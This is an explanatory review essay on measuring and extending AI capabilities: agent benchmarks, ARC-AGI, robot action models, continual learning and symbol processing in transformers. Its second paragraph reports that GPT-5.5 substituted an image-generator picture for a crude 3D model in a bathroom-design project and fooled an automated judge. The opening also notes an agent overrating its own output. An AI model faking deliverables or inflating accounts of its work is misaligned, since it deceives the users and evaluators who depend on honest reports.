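These scores measure agents, each of which combines a model with the software around it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the setup behind the 15.8%. Fable 5 worked inside Claude Code on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications, with up to 24 hours and $150 per project. Because it tended to overrate its own output, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The original agents had weaker software around them, so the rise since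 2025 comes partly from better setups and partly from better models.

In one failed project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and untextured, so it made the attractive picture with an image generator instead. An automated judge that had agreed with human judges on earlier models put GPT-5.5's score at 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.25% from human judges, because catching such a fake requires opening the 3D file and looking at it. Projects that took people longer were not harder for the agents. They could finish in minutes programming that takes people hours, but could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game.

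Doing well on a broad range of tests can also overstate how useful a model is in a particular workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them lead its general index of AI capabilities.

### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

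François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks that a score on any fixed set of tasks measures the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill is not intelligence, because developers can buy as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Intelligence, on his account, is the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Leaving out the weights in his full formula, the core of it is

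$$I \sim \operatorname*{average}_{T}\ \frac{GD_T}{P_T + E_T}$$

For each task $T$, $GD_T$ is how far the task differs from what the system has encountered before, $P_T$ is the relevant knowledge it started with, and $E_T$ is the experience it needed. AlphaZero is very skilled at Go, but its $E_T$ is also very high because it played 21 million training games.

In the first two ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a transformation, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, provided the human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

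The leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. Scores then rose quickly, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows.

| Model, date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6, September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
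| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The results of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek's model support Chollet's distinction, since both had nearly mastered the first grid test but could do very little in the games. GPT-6's results are harder to attribute to skill alone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. By the test's own measure of efficiency, it learned the games faster than people did.

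That result depended on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. With the same weights, its best score was 99.9% in a second setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. A person playing the games remembers their earlier thoughts without outside help, so ARC Prize reasonably expects a future AGI to succeed in the standard setup.

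The test also measures only part of Chollet's fraction. Counting actions measures the experience gained within a game but not prior knowledge, and a large model has far more of that than any person. Even so, Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the advance impressive but expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks, which is consistent with what Hong found at Epoch two months later.

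### Robots

Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. The theory of human intelligence they started from is broader, and the version that *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises includes touch, smell and bodily movement among its 16 broad abilities. A complete agent needs at least some of these physical abilities.

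The main attempt to bring movement into a general model is the vision-language-action model. Developers take a network trained on pictures and text and train it further on recordings of robots, usually with a person steering. The resulting model takes in a camera image and an instruction and outputs a movement. Like Gato, Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) produces movements as tokens. Each part of a movement, such as how far to shift the gripper to the left, takes one of 256 values. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in situations absent from its robot training, compared with 32% for a predecessor without the same training on web data.

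Producing one token at a time is slow for fine movements. The company Physical Intelligence used a different method for its π0 model (2024), which plans 50 successive movements at once. It starts with random numbers $A^0$ and refines them in ten small steps of size $\delta$:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\,v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot observes, including the instruction, and $v_\theta$ is a network that has learned in which direction to change the numbers so that they form a sensible movement.

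Its successor, π0.5 (2025), could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and pictures from the web. The model can generalise, but not reliably. In the tests by Zholus and colleagues described earlier, it picked up and placed an object in about half of trials. Senyu Fei and colleagues reported in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) that several such models scored about 95% on a standard set of simulated tasks, but below 30% when the camera or the robot's starting position changed modestly. The models also often ignored changes to the instruction, which suggests that they had memorised what to do in a familiar scene.

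A shortage of hours alone cannot explain why robots are clumsier than children. π0 was trained on 10,000 hours of robot data, fewer than the 16,000 waking hours that LeCun attributes to a four-year-old. But in November 2025 the company Generalist announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation, about seventeen times the child's total. The child's hours are richer because they include touch and the sense of force, and because the child decides what to try next. A robot model trained on recordings learns mostly from someone else's successful movements.

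### Which tasks count

In December 2025, LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are extremely general. LeCun answered with a calculation. Suppose the optic nerve carries a million signals, each either on or off, and a visual task is to answer yes or no for every possible pattern. The number of possible tasks is

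$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

A brain with $10^{14}$ connections, each described by 32 bits, has at most $2^{3.2\times10^{15}}$ possible configurations, so it can perform only a vanishingly small share of those tasks.

The arithmetic is right, but nearly all the tasks counted have answers that follow no pattern. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson, LeCun's colleague at New York University, argues with Micah Goldblum and others that real problems do have patterns. Under the no free lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other on average across all possible tasks. They show that data from very different fields share a tendency towards simple patterns, and that neural networks favour such patterns too. Networks designed for images, for example, could compress tables of unrelated data. If the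 tasks that matter share enough structure, one learner can be good at most of them.

How broad a person or model looks depends on which tasks are counted. People are narrow specialists if every possible task counts, but the best models look broad when the list is made up of freelance projects or expert questions. Almost any adult would do better than any robot on a list weighted towards housework. LeCun's calculation leaves open how much the structure in text and pictures helps with physical work. Physical Intelligence tested this by training versions of π0.5 without some of the data. Leaving out recordings from other robots made the model worse at housework generally, while leaving out the web data hurt mainly when it had to handle unfamiliar kinds of object.

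## Whether deep learning systems can keep learning after training

A trained model's weights normally stop changing when its developer releases it. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' test of AGI, and it is the practice that Silver and Sutton most want to end. Soar and ACT-R, by contrast, learn while they run. Deep learning researchers have developed several substitutes for this kind of learning, most of which store new information outside the weights.

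### Why released models have fixed weights

Released models are kept fixed partly because of testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, reviews by people who try to make it misbehave and, increasingly, approval from outside bodies. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights leaves the running model untested. The paper considers this a bigger drawback than the computing time. The same weights also serve many users, so a private detail or a deliberate falsehood from one user's conversation could turn up in another's.

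The other reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new makes it worse at what it learned earlier. A network with two weights and output $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is enough to show how this happens.

1. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 2. Training has ended with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, which gets it right.
2. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 0. The network outputs 1, which is too high.
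3. Gradient descent lowers $w_1$ until the error is gone, at $w_1 = 0$. It leaves $w_2$ alone, because $w_2$ was multiplied by zero and had no effect on the output.
4. On task A, the network now outputs 0 + 1 = 1, which is wrong.

The weights $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 2$ would solve both tasks, but the error on task B does not direct training towards them. If the training had mixed the two tasks, task A's error would have pushed $w_2$ up while task B's pushed $w_1$ down. Developers usually prevent forgetting this way, by shuffling all the data together. A model that kept learning while in use would encounter new material in sequence, without the old examples to train on.

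Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the problem in 1989 by teaching a neural network to add. They trained it first on sums involving 1, such as 5 + 1, and then on sums involving 2. After one round of training on the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly.

Modern language models forget too. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained the model by repeating each fact in two fixed formats, it correctly answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts after learning the twentieth. When they instead used 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46%.

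Teaching the later facts with varied examples raised retention of an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while how the researchers had taught the earlier fact made no clear difference. They also tried to push successive updates into separate directions so that the updates would interfere less with each other. This hardly helped, though the updates had overlapped very little to begin with.

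The model sometimes retained part of a fact after it could no longer answer questions about it. In 54 cases, it failed every question about a fact it had learned by repetition, but the probability it assigned to the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the increase from training.

### How Soar and ACT-R learn while they run

Soar learns largely by adding new structures, so it does not have to adjust weights that other knowledge depends on. The mechanism called chunking turns the result of deliberate work into a rule. Take again the Soar agent that has to count up from three to add 3 and 4. When its substate produces seven, Soar traces back through the rules that led to the answer and finds which features of the original situation they relied on. It then builds a new rule that goes straight from those features to the result. The next time the agent has to add three and four, the rule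 fires and no impasse occurs. (Soar's developers call the new rule a chunk, but in ACT-R a chunk is a stored fact.)

Soar can learn a rule from a single experience. ACT-R has a similar mechanism that merges two rules that fire in succession, but the merged rule starts with a low utility, so ACT-R has to create it repeatedly before choosing it over the originals. This gradual learning is closer to how people acquire a skill through practice. Laird reports that researchers who wanted Soar to match human learning closely had to modify it so that it also needed repetition.

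Soar's episodic memory records what has happened to the agent by automatically storing snapshots of working memory, leaving out the contents of substates. To recall something, the agent creates a partial description, such as a red cup on a table, and Soar retrieves the most recent episode that fits it completely, or the best partial match if none does. The agent can then step forwards or backwards through neighbouring episodes to replay a sequence of events. For example, it can find out where it last saw an object and what it did next.

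Adding a rule for 3 + 4 does not change the rule for 2 + 5, so these mechanisms do not cause catastrophic forgetting. However, a rule can fire in a situation where it does not apply, and a memory that only grows becomes slow to search. Soar can therefore delete learned rules that it rarely uses.

ACT-R never deletes a stored fact but lets it become harder to retrieve. What changes is the chunk's base-level activation, the first term of the activation formula for instance-based learning:

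$$B = \ln\Big(\sum_k t_k^{-d}\Big)$$

As before, $t_k$ is the time since use $k$. The decay rate $d$ is usually 0.5. Suppose a model used a fact 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. Raising a number to the power −0.5 means dividing 1 by its square root, so

$$B = \ln(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = \ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$$

The time needed to retrieve the fact is proportional to $e^{-B}$. If the fact goes unused for another 100 seconds, the sum falls to 0.26 and $B$ to −1.35, so retrieval takes about three times as long. A further 100 seconds increases the retrieval time by only about a third. Forgetting is fast at first and then slow, as it is in people.

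The chance of recalling the fact at all is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\tau - B)/s}}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $s$ measures random noise. With $\tau = -1$ and $s = 0.4$, for instance, the first 100 seconds of disuse would lower the chance of recall from 87% to 29%. Each use adds a new term to the sum, so a fact that the model has practised often lasts longer, and one successful recall makes the next easier.

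### Keeping new information outside the weights

Deep learning's substitutes differ mainly in what they keep and for how long.

| Substitute | What it keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | The text of the examples | Until the session ends |
| Longer context | More of the session's text | Until the session ends or the space runs out |
| Retrieval | Documents in a searchable store | Until someone removes them |
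| The agent's own notes | Whatever the model wrote down | Until the agent edits or deletes them |
| Periodic retraining | Changes to the model's weights | Until later training overwrites them |
| Weights updated during use | Changes to some of the weights | Usually until the end of the text |

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Suppose the prompt lists invented words with their translations and ends with one of those words. Attention can find the earlier occurrence of the word and copy what followed it. A single example may be enough. When O'Neill and colleagues put an invented fact in the prompt, the original model gave acceptable answers to 91% of questions about it, compared with 4% without the fact. (They graded these answers more leniently than in the test of forgetting, so the 91% and the 46% are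 not directly comparable.)

New material can displace old material even within one prompt. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) gave a language model material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and had it translate them into English. The model learned from the material when given each language separately. When given both in sequence, it translated little better than it could from its original training alone.

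Longer contexts let a model take in more new material. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention needs. Models may also miss information in a long context. A small transformer that Behrouz and colleagues trained found a long code in 4,000 tokens of text 78% of the time, but in 16,000 tokens only 41% of the time. The largest current models are far better at this, and some accept a million tokens, but an agent that works for months will fill a context of any fixed length.

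Retrieval keeps documents in an external store. A search program finds passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The store can be enormous, and correcting a fact takes a single edit. But the search may miss a passage that matters if it does not resemble the question. For example, to find out where a ball is, a model might need one sentence in which Mary picks it up and another, many pages later, in which she goes to the garden. The search may miss the second sentence because it does not mention the ball. On BABILong, a test that scatters facts like these through very long texts, a Llama model with retrieval did worse than a Google memory network that had about one-seventieth as many weights. However, only the memory network had been trained on the task.

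An agent can also write its own notes and read them later. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested two versions of this idea. In one, the model keeps a playbook of advice and adds or drops entries as it gains experience. In the other, it repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps the versions that score best.

The playbook helped an agent carry out tasks in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. For example, the agent might have to create a label, rename it and then apply it to a particular message. On three-step tasks, the playbook raised the success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%.

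The rewritten instructions were less durable. They improved a model's answers to financial questions by almost 40%, but when the model moved on to biology and rewrote them again, nearly all of the gain disappeared. In another test, the model had to learn facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia. Rewriting the instructions taught it more of these than any other method, but its score on facts that had not changed fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Notes can therefore suffer from a kind of forgetting too, because the model revises them to suit its current task. (The paper used mainly a model with 8 billion weights, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and larger models may keep better notes.)

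### Changing the weights

Periodic retraining is the most direct way to update a model. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers do this centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, rather than after each conversation. They can mix old data with the new to limit forgetting, and test the result before release. Every user then gets the same updated model, which is not adapted to their individual work.

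*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also compared ways of retraining. In self-distillation, the model learns new material while a copy of its earlier self serves as a teacher, keeping it close to its old behaviour. When the model was trained on three unrelated subjects in turn, only this method left it at or above its starting level on all three. But self-distillation did badly on the Wikipedia facts, and the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning did better on changed facts, though its average gain was only 1.6 points, and it did badly at predicting share prices, where the reward is mostly noise. Methods that preserve a model's old knowledge also preserve its errors, so continual learning requires a way to identify which information is out of date.

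Other researchers let some of the weights change while the model is in use. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added a small memory network to a transformer. For each token, the model computes two vectors, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the memory $M$ learns to produce the value when given the key. Its loss is $\ell = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$, and its weights change with every token:

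$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + U_t, \qquad U_t = \eta_t\,U_{t-1} - \theta_t\,g_t$$

Here $U_t$ is the update, and $g_t$, the gradient of the loss, measures surprise. The gradient is small when the memory already predicts the value well, so an unexpected token changes the memory more. The number $\eta_t$ sets how much of the previous update, $U_{t-1}$, carries over, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprise. $\theta_t$ sets the size of the new step, and $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to erase. The rest of the model learns during training how to set all three numbers for each token. In ACT-R, each fact fades at a rate that depends on its history of use, whereas $\alpha_t$ fades the whole memory at once.

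The Titans models were small, with up to 760 million weights. In the hardest of three search tests, the best version found an item in 16,000 tokens of text 95% of the time, while Mamba2, a rival design that also compresses what it reads, never did. A version trained for the BABILong benchmark beat GPT-4 on it, though GPT-4 had no such training. All these tests took place within a single text, so they showed better short-term memory but did not show that the model could remember anything the next day. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the results were hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

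In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues compare a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, the condition Henry Molaison had. The model can draw on the current conversation and on what it learned in training, but it retains nothing from the time between. In their terms, a transformer's parts change at only two speeds, since attention responds to every token and the perceptrons never change after training. Their design, Hope, replaces each perceptron with a chain of several, each updating at its own rate. The fast ones adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slow ones retain patterns that persist.

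When Behrouz and colleagues repeated the test with two languages, a version with three extra levels of memory almost regained the quality that ordinary in-context learning had achieved on each language separately. Hope also did best at learning new categories in stages, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. But Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved", because a network with limited capacity has to forget something to make room for new information.

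Several successors appeared in 2026. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, added this kind of memory to an existing model by updating one matrix in its perceptrons after every chunk of text. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. The update stores information useful for predicting the next tokens, whereas earlier methods mostly stored the current one. With some further training, a model with 4 billion weights improved on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, used a related method to raise the scores of four existing models by 2.9 to 4.1 points on tests with texts of up to 32,000 tokens. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tried Feng's method on lasting changes, but the model learned almost nothing because its weights return to their original values before each new input.

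*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap with a model that alternates between taking in new information and a period of "sleep". During sleep, the model activates spare weights in its slower parts and trains them to reproduce what its faster parts have recently learned, which leaves the older weights unchanged. It then "dreams" by generating its own practice material and training on it with reinforcement learning. The researchers report that sleep helped the model take in new facts and learn several tasks in sequence. But a model that needs new weights for new knowledge must either keep growing or eventually overwrite what it learned earlier.

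### A transformer as a memory inside Soar

In *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* (2023), Laird, Wray and colleagues proposed adding a transformer to Soar, a cognitive architecture that already learns continually. The transformer would serve as another long-term memory and keep learning from the agent's own experience while the agent runs. Each time working memory changed, it would learn to predict the next changes. It would model the agent's perceptions, thoughts and actions, with language as only one part. Its predictions would go into a separate buffer, where Soar's rules could use them to detect unusual situations or predict the effect of an action.

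Soar would keep its episodic memory alongside a transformer because they would have different uses. An agent can use episodic memory to recall exactly what it promised somebody last week, and it could use a transformer to predict what sort of promise it would be likely to make in a new situation.

Laird and colleagues list five obstacles.

- **Format.** A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, but Soar's working memory is a network of linked symbols, and many of them can change at once.
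- **Learning in sequence.** Transformers train on large shuffled collections of data, and learning from one event after another may cause catastrophic forgetting.
- **Initial knowledge.** The agent needs to know how to use the predictions, and it is unclear whether a programmer would have to supply that knowledge.
- **Too little experience.** One agent's life provides far less data than the Internet, and each event happens only once.
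- **Speed.** The transformer has to learn and respond quickly enough to keep up with the world. Soar itself can wait for a slow memory, since its modules run independently.

Their fallback is also a form of sleep. A robot could work for eight hours with a fixed transformer, relying on Soar's other memories for anything new, and then replay the day's episodes to retrain the transformer overnight. Episodic memory would supply the old examples needed to keep the transformer from forgetting what it had learned before.

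The proposal came without an implementation, but later experiments are relevant to it. O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that replaying each event in the same form would work badly, because their model retained far more when it trained on varied versions. Dreaming, as Behrouz and colleagues use the term, is one way to produce that variety. Neither study shows that the whole proposal would work in an agent that must act in real time.

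### Whether stored notes count as learning

If experience lastingly changes what a system does, one can reasonably say that the system has learned, wherever the change is stored. Cognitive architectures support this position. ACT-R learns a fact by storing a symbolic structure, called a chunk, outside its rules and later copying it into working memory, much as a retrieval program copies a passage into a prompt. Researchers don't generally regard ACT-R's declarative memory as a workaround. *Generative Agents*, a 2023 simulation of a small town populated by language models, ranked its characters' stored memories by recency, importance and relevance. ACT-R also uses recency and relevance to select which chunk to retrieve.

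Laird and colleagues write of in-context learning that "it seems odd to call it learning", because the adaptation disappears with the context. They do credit the characters in *Generative Agents* with persistent learning, although the underlying model stays the same. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to notes that are kept after the context is gone.

A stronger objection to notes is that they hold only what a model can put into words. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much worse at the ARC-AGI-3 games with only its own notes than with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning, so the notes evidently lacked something useful. The model also has to read and interpret a note every time, however often it has done the task, whereas ACT-R and Soar turn repeated reasoning into rules that make the reasoning unnecessary.

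In the years after his operation, Molaison practised tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He got better from one day to the next, although he never remembered having done it before. By contrast, an agent with fixed weights and a notebook can keep a record of every lesson without becoming more practised.

For facts, notes and retrieval serve much the same purpose as an architecture's declarative memory, and at present they do so more reliably than training the weights. For skills, they are a partial substitute. Written advice helped the agent in the Gmail tests. In the same tests, a smaller model went from failing every three-step task to completing 40% of them after training on a stronger agent's successful attempts. The two results come from different models, so they do not show which method is better, but it seems unlikely that advice alone could have given the smaller model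 this ability.

Even if updating weights worked well, notes would still have the advantage that people can read, correct and delete them, whereas nobody can yet look at a changed set of weights and list what the model has learned. Testing is still a problem with notes, though, because an agent that consults a year of its own notes may behave quite differently from the one its developers approved.

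## Whether networks acquire the symbol processing that cognitive architectures build in

Production rules in ACT-R and Soar can contain variables, so one addition rule works for any pair of numbers. A transformer's architecture has no such rules. If a task requires them, training has to create something equivalent in the weights. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether training can do this in neural networks, and what it would mean if it did.

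### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the mind's general structure cannot be that of a neural network. Their main evidence was the systematicity of thought. For example, anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs".

Symbol structures explain this easily. Both thoughts have the same symbols and the same structure, with subject and object exchanged, so a process that operates on that structure can handle both. The networks of the 1980s worked by association. Such a network might learn to go from "A and B" to "A" because the two had often occurred together in training, whereas a rule of logic applies to any statement of that form, however rare.

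Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of new sentences. Adding memory to a conventional computer doesn't change its program, because the two are separate, but adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore what it computes. This objection largely doesn't apply to transformers, because processing a longer text requires more computation but no new weights.

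They accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, much as a computer chip implements Soar. They argued that the network would then describe the hardware, while the symbols would still describe the mind. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for network theories. A theory that fails to explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought (a system of structured mental symbols) is not an alternative to symbols.

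Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had never rejected structured representations and had made many attempts to build them. The best known is Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3), whichever animal does the chasing. Smolensky's method first multiplies each word's vector, the filler $f_i$, by a vector $r_i$ for its role in the sentence:

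$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which produces a small table. With (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, and leaving out the verb, the two sentences now differ:

$$T_{\text{cats chase dogs}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad T_{\text{dogs chase cats}} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

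Multiplying either table by the subject's vector recovers the word that fills that role.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a theory should explain why human thought has to be systematic, not just show that a network can be. They argued that nothing in a network's design forces it to use tensor products. This standard is also difficult for symbol systems to meet. As Kenneth Aizawa pointed out, a programmer can easily write a grammar that accepts "dogs chase cats" and rejects "cats chase dogs". Other critics replied that people can be less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025).

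### From SCAN to training on many grammars

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument in 2018 with SCAN, a set of 20,910 short commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means to jump and jump again, and "walk left" means to turn left and then walk. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on a random 80% of the commands. Their best overall network got 99.8% of the rest right.

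The network did much worse when the test commands differed from the training commands in a consistent way. When it trained only on short action sequences and the test required longer ones, it got about 14% right. In another version, the networks learned "jump" only by itself but saw other verbs in every kind of combination, such as "walk twice" and "run twice". When they then had to carry out commands like "jump twice", the best network got only about 1% right.

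This was good evidence that success on randomly chosen examples does not require a general rule, but weaker evidence about what networks can ever learn. The networks had been trained on no other language, and all their training examples were consistent with "jump" being a word that never combines with others. People reject that possibility because they have a lifetime's experience of how words behave.

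Lake and Baroni's next major study, published in *Nature* in 2023, gave a network some of that experience. They trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each task, the network received a few invented words with their meanings, given as sequences of coloured circles, and then had to interpret new combinations. A word that meant "red" in one task could mean "three times" in the next, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to learn to work out a grammar from examples. Lake and Baroni call this method meta-learning for compositionality.

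The network was right about 82% of the time on a grammar it had not seen, compared with about 81% for people. It also made similar mistakes, which is less surprising given that its training deliberately included human-like errors. The same method nearly eliminated errors on SCAN's "jump" test.

But the network failed every item in the SCAN test with longer action sequences, and Lake and Baroni acknowledged that it does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it was not trained on. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the study a proof of principle and questioned whether the method would scale up. In 2025 Tim Woydt and colleagues argued that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of the training setup. The result still refutes the claim that an ordinary network cannot combine words systematically, but the network acquired this ability from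 tasks that people designed to teach it.

Large language models get varied practice without anyone designing it. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues had a language model break each SCAN command into simpler ones and solve them in order. With 14 worked examples, it got at least 99% right, even on the longer sequences, compared with 16% using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But SCAN had been public for four years, and the model had already learned what "jump twice" means in English. Griffiths and colleagues also report that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Productivity, at least in grammar, is therefore no longer unique to symbol systems.

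### A production system compiled into a transformer

Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a model uses symbols, so they have studied its mechanism in two ways. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built a transformer from a symbolic program without any training. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, they introduce a small language for writing production rules and a compiler that converts programs in that language into the transformer's weights.

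In their main example, the model sees one string rearranged and has to rearrange another the same way. For example, if "B V D E" becomes "D E V B", then "F G H V K L" should become "K L V F G H", because the rule is to swap whatever is on either side of the V. The symbols mean nothing, so the model cannot rely on knowledge of the world.

The translation uses attention to carry out one rule per layer. Each token's vector has separate sections for separate variables, such as what the symbol is and which part of the pattern it belongs to. The network computes a query from the current token, which describes what to look for, and a key and a value from each token it can attend to. Matching the query to a key tests the rule's condition, and the value then adds new information to the current token's vector, which performs the rule's action.

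The resulting network scored 100% on 1,000 examples from each of four test sets, including sets with new words and longer strings. Networks that learned the same task from data struggled with the unfamiliar sets. Smolensky and colleagues also proved that the language is Turing-complete, so it can express any computation a computer can perform, given enough memory and time. They did this by translating each instruction of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into five production rules.

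This answers a strong form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection, that networks are inherently unsuited to symbol processing. But the network differs from a standard transformer in that its attention is all-or-nothing instead of spread over many tokens, it has no perceptrons, and it can repeat a block of layers until a condition is met. In the version Smolensky and colleagues tested, a symbol could not play two parts in the same pattern, so a formula with two pairs of brackets needed two kinds of bracket. They say they studied what a transformer can compute and not what it can learn.

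### Symbolic mechanisms in trained models

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 70B, a language model that nobody had designed to use symbols. They adapted a task that Gary Marcus and colleagues had given to seven-month-old infants in the 1990s to argue that people have rules with variables. The prompt gives two examples of a pattern, such as "lamp river lamp" and "stone blue stone", followed by "cup tree", which the model has to complete. The answer is "cup" because the pattern is ABA. If the pattern were ABB, the answer would be "tree". The words were random, and the model was right 95% of the time.

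Each transformer layer runs many separate attention operations, called attention heads, in parallel. Yang and colleagues found three kinds of head that worked in sequence.

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads look back from the third word of each example to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on mainly that word's position, which is enough to label the third word as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the labels from the examples to predict that the next word will be an A.
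3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that plays the part of A in the unfinished example, "cup", and copy it to the output.

To find symbol abstraction heads, the researchers compared pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Lamp" ends both "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp", but it is the A of an ABA pattern in the first and the B of an ABB pattern in the second. Copying a symbol abstraction head's output from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the other pattern's answer. Disabling the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to near zero. The researchers had to disable almost all of the less relevant heads in the same layers to have the same effect.

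The model therefore uses something like variables in this task, rather than merely containing them. The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the vectors for A and B also contain some information about the particular words. The task is also very simple, with only two patterns, and the researchers analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly. These findings are far from showing that the same mechanism supports mathematics or law.

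Webb, the senior researcher on that study, followed it up with Li in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026). They trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns, ABA and ABB. They then took the average difference between a network's internal vectors for the two patterns, applied it to a new prompt, and counted how often the network's answer changed to the one the other pattern would give.

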